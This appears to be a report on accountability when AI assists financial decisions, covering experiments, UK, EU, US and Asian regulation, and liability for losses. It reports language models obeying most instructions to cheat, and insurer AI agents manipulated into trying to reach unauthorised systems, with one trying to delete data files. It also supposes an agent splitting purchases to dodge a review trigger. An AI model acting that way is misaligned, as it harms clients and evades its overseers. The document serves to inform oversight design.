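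Bankers and analysts mostly instruct AI in ordinary language, which can be as precise as an explicit rule or as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die task, once for a person and once for a language model. The writers described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, a rate similar to that with explicit rules. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than the person. In a similar experiment on tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

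The larger difference was in how often agents followed dishonest instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A fund that replaces a junior analyst with an AI may therefore lose someone who would have refused to invent a growth rate. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so current systems may refuse more or less often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective, so a firm would have to write a separate ban for each kind of task.

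An AI can also lead people to cheat by suggesting it. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty reported an average die roll of 4.99, compared with 4.22 for those who read no advice. Honest reports would average 3.5. Advice encouraging honesty had no effect. An AI draft that argues for a high valuation may similarly influence a reviewer who has a reason to want one.

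Delegation does not always make conduct worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. The die and tax tasks rewarded lying, whereas selfishness in this game could cost the whole group its money. Results from either kind of task are probably a poor guide to valuations that nobody has a motive to distort.

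### Whether people feel less responsible

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment on how people feel when they share a decision with a machine. It involved 399 people, mostly students. The person deciding could take 6 units of money and leave a recipient with 1, or choose an equal split of 5 each. Some people decided alone, while others decided with a second person or a computer. In shared decisions, the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. The computer copied the choices of people in earlier sessions, so it was as likely as a human partner to choose the unequal split.

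Before they knew the outcome, the participants rated their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100:

| Comparison | Responsibility for the outcome | Guilt about an unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with a human partner | 14.1 points higher | 5.0 points higher (not significant) |
| Computer partner, compared with a human partner | 2.4 points lower (not significant) | 0.9 points higher (not significant) |

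People also chose the selfish option somewhat more often with a partner than alone, and most often when that partner was human, but these differences were not significant either. Only about 60 people made active decisions under each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

When Kirchkamp and Strobel report that the machine had no effect on responsibility or guilt, they are comparing a computer with a human partner, not with a person deciding alone. The published differences imply that people felt about 16 points less responsible with a computer than alone, although the paper does not test that comparison. An analyst who used to work with a colleague and now works with an AI might feel no different, while one who used to value companies by herself might feel less responsible.

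A conference version of the paper, by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported that the machine strongly affected how responsible people felt. In the later version, only one measure differs significantly between human and computer partners. People felt 19 points more responsible for their co-player's payment when a computer made that player's choice. This makes sense, because the co-player then had no say but still had money at stake.

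PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes a more direct comparison between working alone and working with a virtual partner. Participants said they felt less control and responsibility with the partner. But they also perceived less time between their action and its result, which psychologists treat as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. People's reports of their responsibility may therefore differ from how they experience their actions. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so it is unclear whether people who cheated by giving the AI a vague goal felt any better about it.

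There is less evidence about investing on other people's behalf, and it mostly concerns behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors* reports that people made more effort when investing for others than for themselves, but delegated to an efficient automated adviser in about 40% of cases either way. If they had used the adviser mainly to avoid blame, they would probably have delegated more often when investing for others.

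*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The bankers did not override the AI inefficiently. The experiment measured the quality of the advice and whether customers took it, but these measures don't show whether the bankers felt answerable for their decisions, since a banker can make good decisions either way.

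### How others punish delegation

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether a person escapes punishment by delegating to an algorithm. At a German university, 149 people solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether a third person's pay would depend on the decision-maker's own answers or on an agent's. For about half, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the participants did. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

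Average adjustments were positive even after failures, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward:

| After a bad outcome | Own work failed | Agent's work failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was a person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 (p = 0.559) |
| Agent was an algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 (p = 0.041) |

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment and delegating to a person does not. The figures support this only weakly. The conclusion depends on the gap between the two differences, 4.43 and 0.97, and the paper does not report a test of that gap. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time. The participants did not seem to expect leniency either, since they did not delegate to the algorithm significantly more often than to a person (56% versus 46%).

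Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. Delegating to an AI therefore does not reliably protect people from blame.

Studies of advice are closer to the reviewer's position, because someone who receives advice still makes the decision. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a climate charity received 40. Some had first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each kind of choice, and every point they spent cost the decision-maker three. They spent, on average:

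| Choice | No advice | Advice to keep everything | Advice to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Shared with the charity | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Evaluators punished selfish people about 20% less if they had followed advice to be selfish, and about 13% more if they had ignored advice to share. They also punished people who shared despite advice to be selfish slightly more than people who shared without any advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference to punishment, even though evaluators rated selfish people as more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person.

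Experiments with mock jurors give mixed results. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes one in which participants viewed doctors who followed an AI's advice favourably, even when the advice was wrong and harmed the patient. In auditing, Libby and Witz found that jurors blamed an audit firm less for an apparent conflict of interest when AI had carried out the work. But Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors saw more negligence when AI, rather than the audit team, chose which anomalies to follow up. Using AI may help a defendant whose impartiality is in doubt but hurt one who seems to have delegated a professional judgement. If so, an analyst who failed to judge a growth rate could not count on the use of AI as an excuse.

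Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred a human adviser to an algorithm.

### Why a reviewer might sign a draft she doubts

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability q that an AI's draft is wrong. Approving a wrong draft would cost her F, in reputation or bonus, and rejecting a right one would cost her R. If she cares only about herself, she rejects the draft when

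q·F > (1 − q)·R, which means q > R / (F + R)

If rejecting a correct draft is as bad for an analyst as approving a wrong one, she rejects any draft that is more likely wrong than right. If it is three times as bad, she rejects a draft only when she is more than 75% sure it contains an error, so she would sign one even if she were 60% sure that its 3% growth figure was too high.

The fund would want her to reject drafts far more readily. In the earlier net-value example, a missed error cost it 100 and a mistaken rejection cost it 60, so it would want her to reject any draft more than 37.5% (60 / 160) likely to be wrong. She therefore acts against the fund's interest whenever she signs a draft she considers between 37.5% and 75% likely to be wrong. This differs from automation bias because she has judged the draft correctly and signs anyway, so training her to spot errors would not help.

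*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this incentive formally. In its main version, the decision-maker bears an extra penalty for a mistake if she made it by departing from the recommendation. In another version, she bears a penalty for any departure, even a correct one. The second version fits a reviewer who has to write a memo and face an annoyed deal team whenever she rejects a draft. If F and R are equal and that trouble is half as bad for her as a mistake, her threshold again rises to 75%.

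The best evidence from real decisions comes from criminal courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied US bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations making mistakes less damaging to the judge, a benefit that an earlier version of the paper calls "reputational cover". The result alone doesn't prove that motive, since judges might also follow a recommendation because they trust it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Albright stresses that a recommendation differs from a prediction because it also includes a course of action, such as which loans to approve. A fund could test whether this matters by giving some analysts the AI's valuation without its "buy" recommendation.

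Fear of lawsuits seems to have a similar effect on auditors. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) reports an experiment in which 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. Yet Skitka's team found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their decisions. The difference may be that people who must justify their work look harder for errors, while people who fear being sued look for a decision they can defend, perhaps by pointing to the software's recommendation.

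The incentives can also lead a cautious analyst to reject too much. If she approves an overpriced purchase, the loss eventually appears in the accounts, but if she wrongly rejects a fair one, the fund may never find out. R is then close to zero unless colleagues resent losing the deal. Regret could also favour either choice. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people regretted a choice more when it went against what others around them did, which favours approval in a firm where everyone follows the AI. But people also regretted relying on AI more than relying on human advice.

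A manager can narrow the gap between F and R by asking the same questions after a bad approval as after a bad rejection: what the analyst knew, which documents she opened, and why she decided as she did. Punishing both mistakes twice as heavily would leave her threshold at 75%, because it depends only on the ratio of F to R. The heavier punishment would give her a stronger reason to investigate before deciding, but that helps only if she has the time and the documents.

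### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the faulty filters that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the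 accident primarily on human error.

The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot also get less practice flying by hand, and this crew had to take over without warning.

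Elish argues that attention focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots and passed over those of designers, managers and regulators. Two accidents cannot show how common this is, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on the case and blamed the manufacturer.

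The analyst who signed the 1,667 million valuation is more like the pilots than the radiotherapy staff, because the 3% was on the page and after the loss anyone can say she should have seen it. If she had four minutes and no filings, she had little more control than they did. Her signature also makes her much easier to identify than the executive who set the time limit or the engineer who decided how the model fills gaps in the evidence.

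Feier and colleagues found leniency towards people who delegated to a machine, which seems to contradict this, but their delegators never saw the algorithm's answers and could not have corrected them. The executive who chose the AI system is in roughly that position, while the analyst reviewed its output. After the same loss, colleagues could therefore excuse the executive because the software failed and blame the analyst because she approved its output. No experiment has yet compared the two roles directly.

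One person can also be blamed heavily after a decision for which everyone else felt little responsibility. This matters because people's sense of responsibility affects how careful they are before a decision. The engineer, the executive and the fund manager may each feel little responsibility because they rely on the analyst's signature. Kirchkamp and Strobel's results suggest that merely sharing a decision can weaken people's sense of responsibility.

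This arrangement is unfair to the analyst, and it also weakens the executive's incentive to prevent errors. If she takes the blame for the last error, he has little reason to prevent the next one by allowing more time for each review. She has good reason to want more time, but she can't authorize it.

The Therac-25 case suggests that the order of blame and investigation matters. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form right after a widely reported failure, before anyone has investigated the system. A fund that names the analyst as responsible on the day it discovers the loss is likely to create one. It would do better to first examine her working conditions and find out whether the supplier had seen the same error before.

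## What regulators require of firms, managers and reviewers

A financial regulator can make the executive who allowed the analyst four minutes per draft justify that decision, even though colleagues may excuse him. In the UK, it would do so under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for areas of a financial firm. Regulators in other countries also hold senior people to account, but they differ on when a person must check an individual AI output.

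### Named managers and reasonable steps

The UK Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for failures that involved many committees. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms, including asset managers, since 2019. Each firm allocates its key areas to senior managers, whom the regulator must approve. A written Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager is accountable for. As Mills explains, managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas.

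A senior manager is not automatically at fault when something goes wrong. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that wants to penalise a manager for the firm's breach has to prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which it did so;
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

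The FCA's principles require a firm to take reasonable care to control its affairs effectively, with adequate risk management. Paying 1,667 million for a company worth 1,429 million is not in itself a breach, but a fund that buys companies based on four-minute reviews may well fall short of that standard. If valuation is in the executive's Statement of Responsibilities, the case would depend on what he did to make the reviews work. His position would be weak if he knew that the analysts could not open the filings, but much better if he had tested reviewers with planted errors and cut their workload when they missed too many.

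Under its guidance, the FCA should judge managers by what they knew or should have known at the time. The fund whose careful analyst could not have detected the missing refunds would therefore probably not be penalised. The regime determines in advance who must explain a failure, but it penalises that person only for something close to fault, so some losses will lead to no penalty.

Senior managers may delegate, but the FCA's conduct rules require them to delegate to an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. An AI system is not a person in law. Nobody can sue or prosecute one, according to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales and is cited by Mills. A manager who lets an AI choose growth rates has therefore not passed responsibility for that task to anyone else.

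The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that widespread use of AI could trigger the duties of several senior managers at once, and thinks it unlikely that one of them could avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The fund's head of investments would have to take reasonable steps over the valuation tool even if the head of technology chose it.

The FCA's individual conduct rules apply to nearly everyone who does financial work at such a firm, including the analyst, who is not a senior manager. They require her to act with due skill, care and diligence. An analyst who signs a draft unread could break that rule even if the valuation turns out to be right.

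### Where Mills expects the regime to come under strain

Mills finds that the regime works well when AI assists people, works alongside them or makes recommendations, although he adds that recommendations may need effective human challenge. The regime becomes more complex to apply when people only approve what the AI has prepared. He identifies the "pressure point" as the stage where people only observe, because meaningful human control is then likely to be hard to demonstrate.

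By his account, it remains clear at every stage who is accountable. The difficulty is proving what that person controlled. A model may change after the firm has tested it, depend on a supplier's data, or pass its output to another company's AI. A manager may then be unable to show how the firm reached a result, and so unable to show that she took reasonable steps to prevent a bad one.

Mills describes a potential gap between the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions and both the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible in practice and that person's ability to exercise meaningful human control. He cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper on responsibility gaps, but his gap is partly different from their culpability gap, in which everyone has a good excuse. In the cases Mills describes, somebody may be at fault but the regulator may be unable to tell who. Better records would help the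 regulator identify that person, but would do little for a manager who has no practical way to control the system.

He expects technology to ease the problem somewhat. Future models may be less opaque, and better assurance tools, which check a system before and after it goes live, could help managers take reasonable steps even when a supplier runs the model.

Mills also warns firms that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. They need to settle what that person is expected to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, how the firm records her challenges and how escalation works. For the analyst, this might mean a duty to compare the growth rate with the filings, access to those filings, the power to delay the purchase, a record of her objection, and a named person who makes the decision when the deal team disagrees with her. Of these, she had at most the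 duty to compare.

No firm that responded to the Review argued for changing the accountability model. Mills also considers personal accountability particularly useful if firms race to adopt AI. A firm focused on growth might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a named individual is less likely to see a personal sanction that way.

He therefore recommends that the FCA keep the regime, track how far firms move towards approval and observation, and clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps. He also says the FCA should expect firms to test AI systems before and after deployment, and should use supervisors' findings to decide whether the rules need more substantial changes. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman also expects the regime to stay as it is, with clarification for autonomous AI to follow.

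Financial firms had asked for that clarification. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the Review that its members wanted clarity on specific uses of AI, particularly where supply chains were complex and included unregulated technology companies. Some members saw value in illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where it had evidence of a clearly defined problem.

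### The FCA's papers of October and November 2026

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had also asked the FCA early in the year to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. The committee wanted the guidance to cover the level of assurance that senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running). They show how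 existing rules apply and add no AI-specific ones, in line with the FCA's long-standing position.

Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny from supervisors and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also sees a risk of firms depending too much on their suppliers. The consultancy Broadstone concluded that AI is not a "regulatory free pass" (Actuarial Post, *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*).

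BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained in November that the examples shine "little light on regulatory expectations", and argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

The complaint has some force because managers cannot learn from examples of good practice how much oversight is enough. Suppose the fund's executive learns that his reviewers catch only a third of planted errors in growth rates. He could give them more time, restrict the tool to small holdings, or tell the board and carry on. He could not tell from an admirable firm's example whether carrying on would be a failure to take reasonable steps.

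A precise standard, such as fifteen minutes per valuation, might require too much time for a small holding in a listed company and far too little for an acquisition. Managers could also treat meeting the number as all they had to do. Worked scenarios like those some TheCityUK members suggested seem better. The FCA could describe the executive's position and say which responses it would accept, without setting a number for every firm.

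On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for developing and deploying AI agents in financial services. Rundle's article had appeared six days earlier, so his criticism applies only to the October paper. The November statement addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, whereas the Senior Managers Regime covers only regulated firms. If an engineer at an outside supplier decides how a model fills gaps in the evidence, neither the engineer nor their boss has a Statement of Responsibilities, and the fund's own managers have to answer for using the model.

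### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

International guidance developed over the same months. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from 10 June to 22 July and published the final version on 15 October. The FSB called the draft a "menu" for boards and senior managers, and neither version binds anyone. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final practices, of which the first four concern the whole organisation and the other eight the life of an AI system:

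| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | Match its use of AI to its strategy and risk appetite, with oversight from senior leaders |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for AI and its risks |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to its existing risk controls and keep records of where it uses AI |
| 4. Adaptability | Revise its controls and skills as the technology changes |
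| 5. Risk assessment | Assess how risky and how important each use is, before and after launch |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose systems that suit the business need and the risk |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Understand how systems reach their outputs, and add controls where it cannot |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor systems regularly |
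| 10. Human oversight | Supervise each use in proportion to its risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber security | Protect against attacks that exploit or target AI |
| 12. Third-party risk | Manage its dependence on outside suppliers |

Firms can satisfy the tenth practice without having a person approve every output. The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of human oversight in the June draft, ranging from direct approval of every decision, to people handling only the exceptions, to high-level command. The draft also covered "kill switches" for stopping a system at once, and ways for people to contest an AI-driven result. It described firms that give each AI agent its own identifier, require human approval before an agent deals with certain external systems, and place controls on financial transactions, especially those involving customers' money.

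In October the FSB went further, calling for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses of agentic AI, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

A fund could work out such a trigger from the net-value formula. Review improves decisions, on average, when the loss that a correction avoids is greater than

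L = ((1 − p)·w·M + K) / (p·d)

The reviewer in the earlier example corrected half of the wrong outputs and spoiled one right output in twenty. Each spoiled output cost £60,000 and each review £1,000. On those figures, the trigger is £74,000 if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and £394,000 if it is wrong in 2%. A trigger that suited last year's model may send people far too many cases this year, so the fund would need to recalculate it whenever it changes models. The fund should also apply the trigger to the total position, using software that the agent does not control. Otherwise an agent could make ten purchases, each just below the trigger, without any review.

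The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now asks them to recognise that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because ordinary management relies on people to do some things unprompted, such as refusing dishonest instructions. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, most human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, while the language models mostly complied. According to DIGIT, the final report also includes a case study of a large life insurer. In the insurer's tests, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

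The FSB (2026) received replies to its draft from banking associations, insurers' groups, AI companies and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and other capital markets firms, broadly agreed with the draft but asked the FSB to keep the practices proportionate and based on principles, not prescriptive. Another respondent, RGP, thought the draft covered risks in far less depth than benefits, because it supported the benefits with detailed case studies but presented most of the risks as general bullet points.

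Firms ask the FCA for more detail and the FSB for less, and both requests make sense for a firm that wants protection. An official example helps a manager defend herself if she followed it, but a detailed requirement exposes her if she did not. Voluntary practices can also come to be treated as requirements over time. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors in many countries. It suggests that firms compare their controls with the list, keep a central inventory of their AI systems and strengthen their checks on suppliers.

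### Checking the output and answering for the process

In May, before the FSB published its draft, Bank of England and FSB executives called review of individual outputs inadequate. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that they wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

Much of the experimental evidence on reviewers supports regulators' requirements. The person in charge of the process can change the conditions that lead reviewers to miss errors, such as the time per draft, the documents supplied and the choice of tool. A firm that relies on an analyst's signature may also stop looking for better controls, such as a rule that blocks any growth rate without a source.

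But a good process can still produce a bad valuation. The executive may reasonably be satisfied with an AI that is wrong in only 2% of cases, but one of those errors may concern the company that the fund is about to buy. Only a person who reviews that draft valuation, or a software check on it, can stop the purchase.

Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* argues that governance, monitoring and human oversight are necessary but do not always show why a firm was justified in relying on a specific output when it made a decision. It proposes that firms keep evidence of that justification for material decisions. If the board asks why the fund paid 1,667 million, someone has to be able to explain where the 3% came from, because the tool being usually right does not justify that particular figure.

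The executive can also learn whether his process works by checking outputs. He could learn more from a few hundred careful reviews than from many thousands of hurried ones. Suppose reviewers with plenty of time examine 150 drafts chosen at random and find no errors. If they would have caught any error, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all drafts are wrong, because at an error rate of 2% or more, the chance of drawing 150 drafts without errors is at most 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If they catch only half of the errors, they must review about 300 drafts and find no errors to give him the same confidence. He would have to plant some errors to find out what share the reviewers catch.

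Using both kinds of control costs more than using one, and each can weaken the other. An executive may approve a poor tool because analysts will check its drafts, and the analysts may trust the tool because the executive approved it. The fund can reduce this risk by writing down who is responsible for what. The analyst would be responsible for the checks she had the time and documents to make, and the executive would be responsible for making sure the analyst had both.

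The FSB's final guidance calls for firms both to make clear who is accountable for AI and to require human approval where the risk justifies it. The officials' criticism is best read as an objection to relying on output review alone, since requiring approval in some cases would make little sense if review were worthless.

Some errors can escape both reviewers' checks and executives' tests. If 50 funds use the same model and it overestimates growth across an industry, each fund's reviewers may see only a few slightly generous valuations, and each executive's test results may look acceptable. Mills considers such shared dependence a problem for regulators to monitor across firms. He finds that the UK's operational resilience rules become more complex to apply even when AI is only an assistant, well before the Senior Managers Regime does.

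### What other jurisdictions require

Rules elsewhere depend heavily on what the AI is used for. The table compares a valuation for a fund's own purchase of a company with a firm's recommendation to many retail clients to buy a share.

| | Valuation for the fund's own purchase | Recommendation to retail clients |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Outside the AI Act's high-risk list; the firm's management is responsible | The same, and personal recommendations must suit the client |
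| US | The adviser's general duties to the fund | A qualified supervisor at a broker must usually approve it before use |
| Hong Kong | Controls in proportion to risk | A person must check its factual accuracy before the client sees it |
| Singapore (proposed) | Controls in proportion to risk | Controls in proportion to risk |

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. In finance, this category covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover company valuations, share rankings, loans to companies or portfolio advice. The Act is meant to protect people's rights and their access to essential services, not to protect investors from bad valuations.

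Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires a bank or insurer that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

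Making reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little, since warnings worked poorly in Virk and Liu's experiment. The duty to give reviewers authority and support is more promising. A loan officer who has four minutes per application and no access to the applicant's documents lacks the necessary support, however well trained she is.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending.

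EU data protection law already limits rubber-stamping in lending by giving people rights against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee sign whatever the score implies. UK law, as amended in 2025, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

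Portfolio advice falls under the EU's investment rules, which require personal recommendations to suit the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators, said in May 2024 that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. For investments, the EU therefore relies mainly on accountability for the process.

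**The United States.** FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have written supervisory procedures and to designate qualified supervisors, called registered principals. A principal must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing, but the firm may choose which transactions to review in detail based on risk.

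Marketing rules are stricter. Rule 2210 requires a principal to approve most of a US broker's communications with retail investors before the broker uses them, whether a person or an AI wrote them. This can apply even to an AI-written brochure with little money at stake, yet no general rule requires a fund's adviser to get human sign-off on an AI valuation used to commit hundreds of millions. The rules differ because retail investors are less able to protect themselves than funds are.

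Investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty, and must have written compliance policies, review them annually and appoint a chief compliance officer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also penalise an adviser who fails to reasonably supervise another person who breaks the law. If software produces unsuitable advice and no employee has broken a rule, there may be no "other person" whom the adviser failed to supervise, and the SEC would probably have to rely on the adviser's own duties. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

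The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would apply controls, including human oversight, that match the rating. An AI that suggests a growth rate to an analyst would score lower on reliance than one whose valuations go straight to an order system. But a firm would be wrong to assume low reliance just because an analyst signs each draft, since she may approve nearly everything.

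Hong Kong comes closest to requiring review of individual outputs. In a November 2024 circular, its Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models to provide clients with investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For these uses, firms must have a human check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. They must also test how robust the model's answers are to changes in the prompt. The circular also makes senior managers responsible for the whole process.

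Reviewers who follow the duty to check facts would catch some of the errors in the investment memos that Luo and colleagues tested, because they could compare the memos' claims with official filings. They are less certain to catch a faulty assumption. Reviewers can check the statement "the company grew by 3% last year", but "we assume growth of 3%" is a judgement, and they could confirm every fact in the draft and still approve it.

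## Who bears the loss when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

A fine for poor oversight normally goes to the state, not to the people who lost money. When the fund pays 1,667 million for a company worth 1,429 million, the seller keeps the extra 238 million and the fund's investors lose that amount. A pension scheme that supplied a tenth of the fund's money loses 23.8 million. The scheme bears that loss unless someone voluntarily compensates the fund or the fund wins a legal claim.

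Nobody can sue an AI, so any claim must be against a person or a company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing law, such as contract, negligence and misrepresentation, can largely deal with harm from AI. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

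### Proving that the valuation was negligent

A fund is usually legally separate from the company that manages it. The fund is the pool of investors' money, while the management company employs the analyst and the executive who sets her workload. The fund's best claim is normally against the management company, for breach of contract or negligence. In either case, the fund would usually have to prove that the company took less care than a reasonably competent one would have, and that this caused the overpayment.

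In property cases, English courts ask whether a valuation lies outside the range that competent valuers could have reached. A 2010 judgment about hotels, *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels*, put the acceptable margin at about 5% either way for a standard house, 10% for a one-off property, and 15% or more for a property with exceptional features. If a court allowed 15% for a private company, the highest acceptable valuation would be 1,643 million, and 1,667 million would be only just too high. The 8% increase caused by the three small mistakes would be well within that margin, so the fund would probably recover nothing for them.

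If the fund proves negligence, a court would normally award it 238 million, the price paid minus the company's true value on the day of the purchase. Suppose a recession then cuts the company's value to 1,000 million. The fund has lost 667 million, but it usually could not claim the other 429 million, because the growth rate did not cause the recession.

The fund could also look beyond the management company, and the company could try to pass on whatever it has to pay:

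| Possible payer | What the claimant would have to prove | What could defeat or reduce the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Management company | It took too little care, or it put its own interests before the fund's | A contract that limits its liability; a valuation within the accepted range |
| Senior manager | He failed in his own duty of care to the management company | Reasonable reliance on competent staff |
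| Analyst | She breached her duty of care to her employer, or personally took on responsibility to the fund | She acted only as an employee; she could not pay |
| Supplier of the valuation tool | The tool did not meet the contract, or the supplier was careless | A cap on damages; a duty on the customer to check outputs |
| Developer of the underlying model | It owed the fund a duty of care and breached it | It had no dealings with the fund; it could not foresee the harm |

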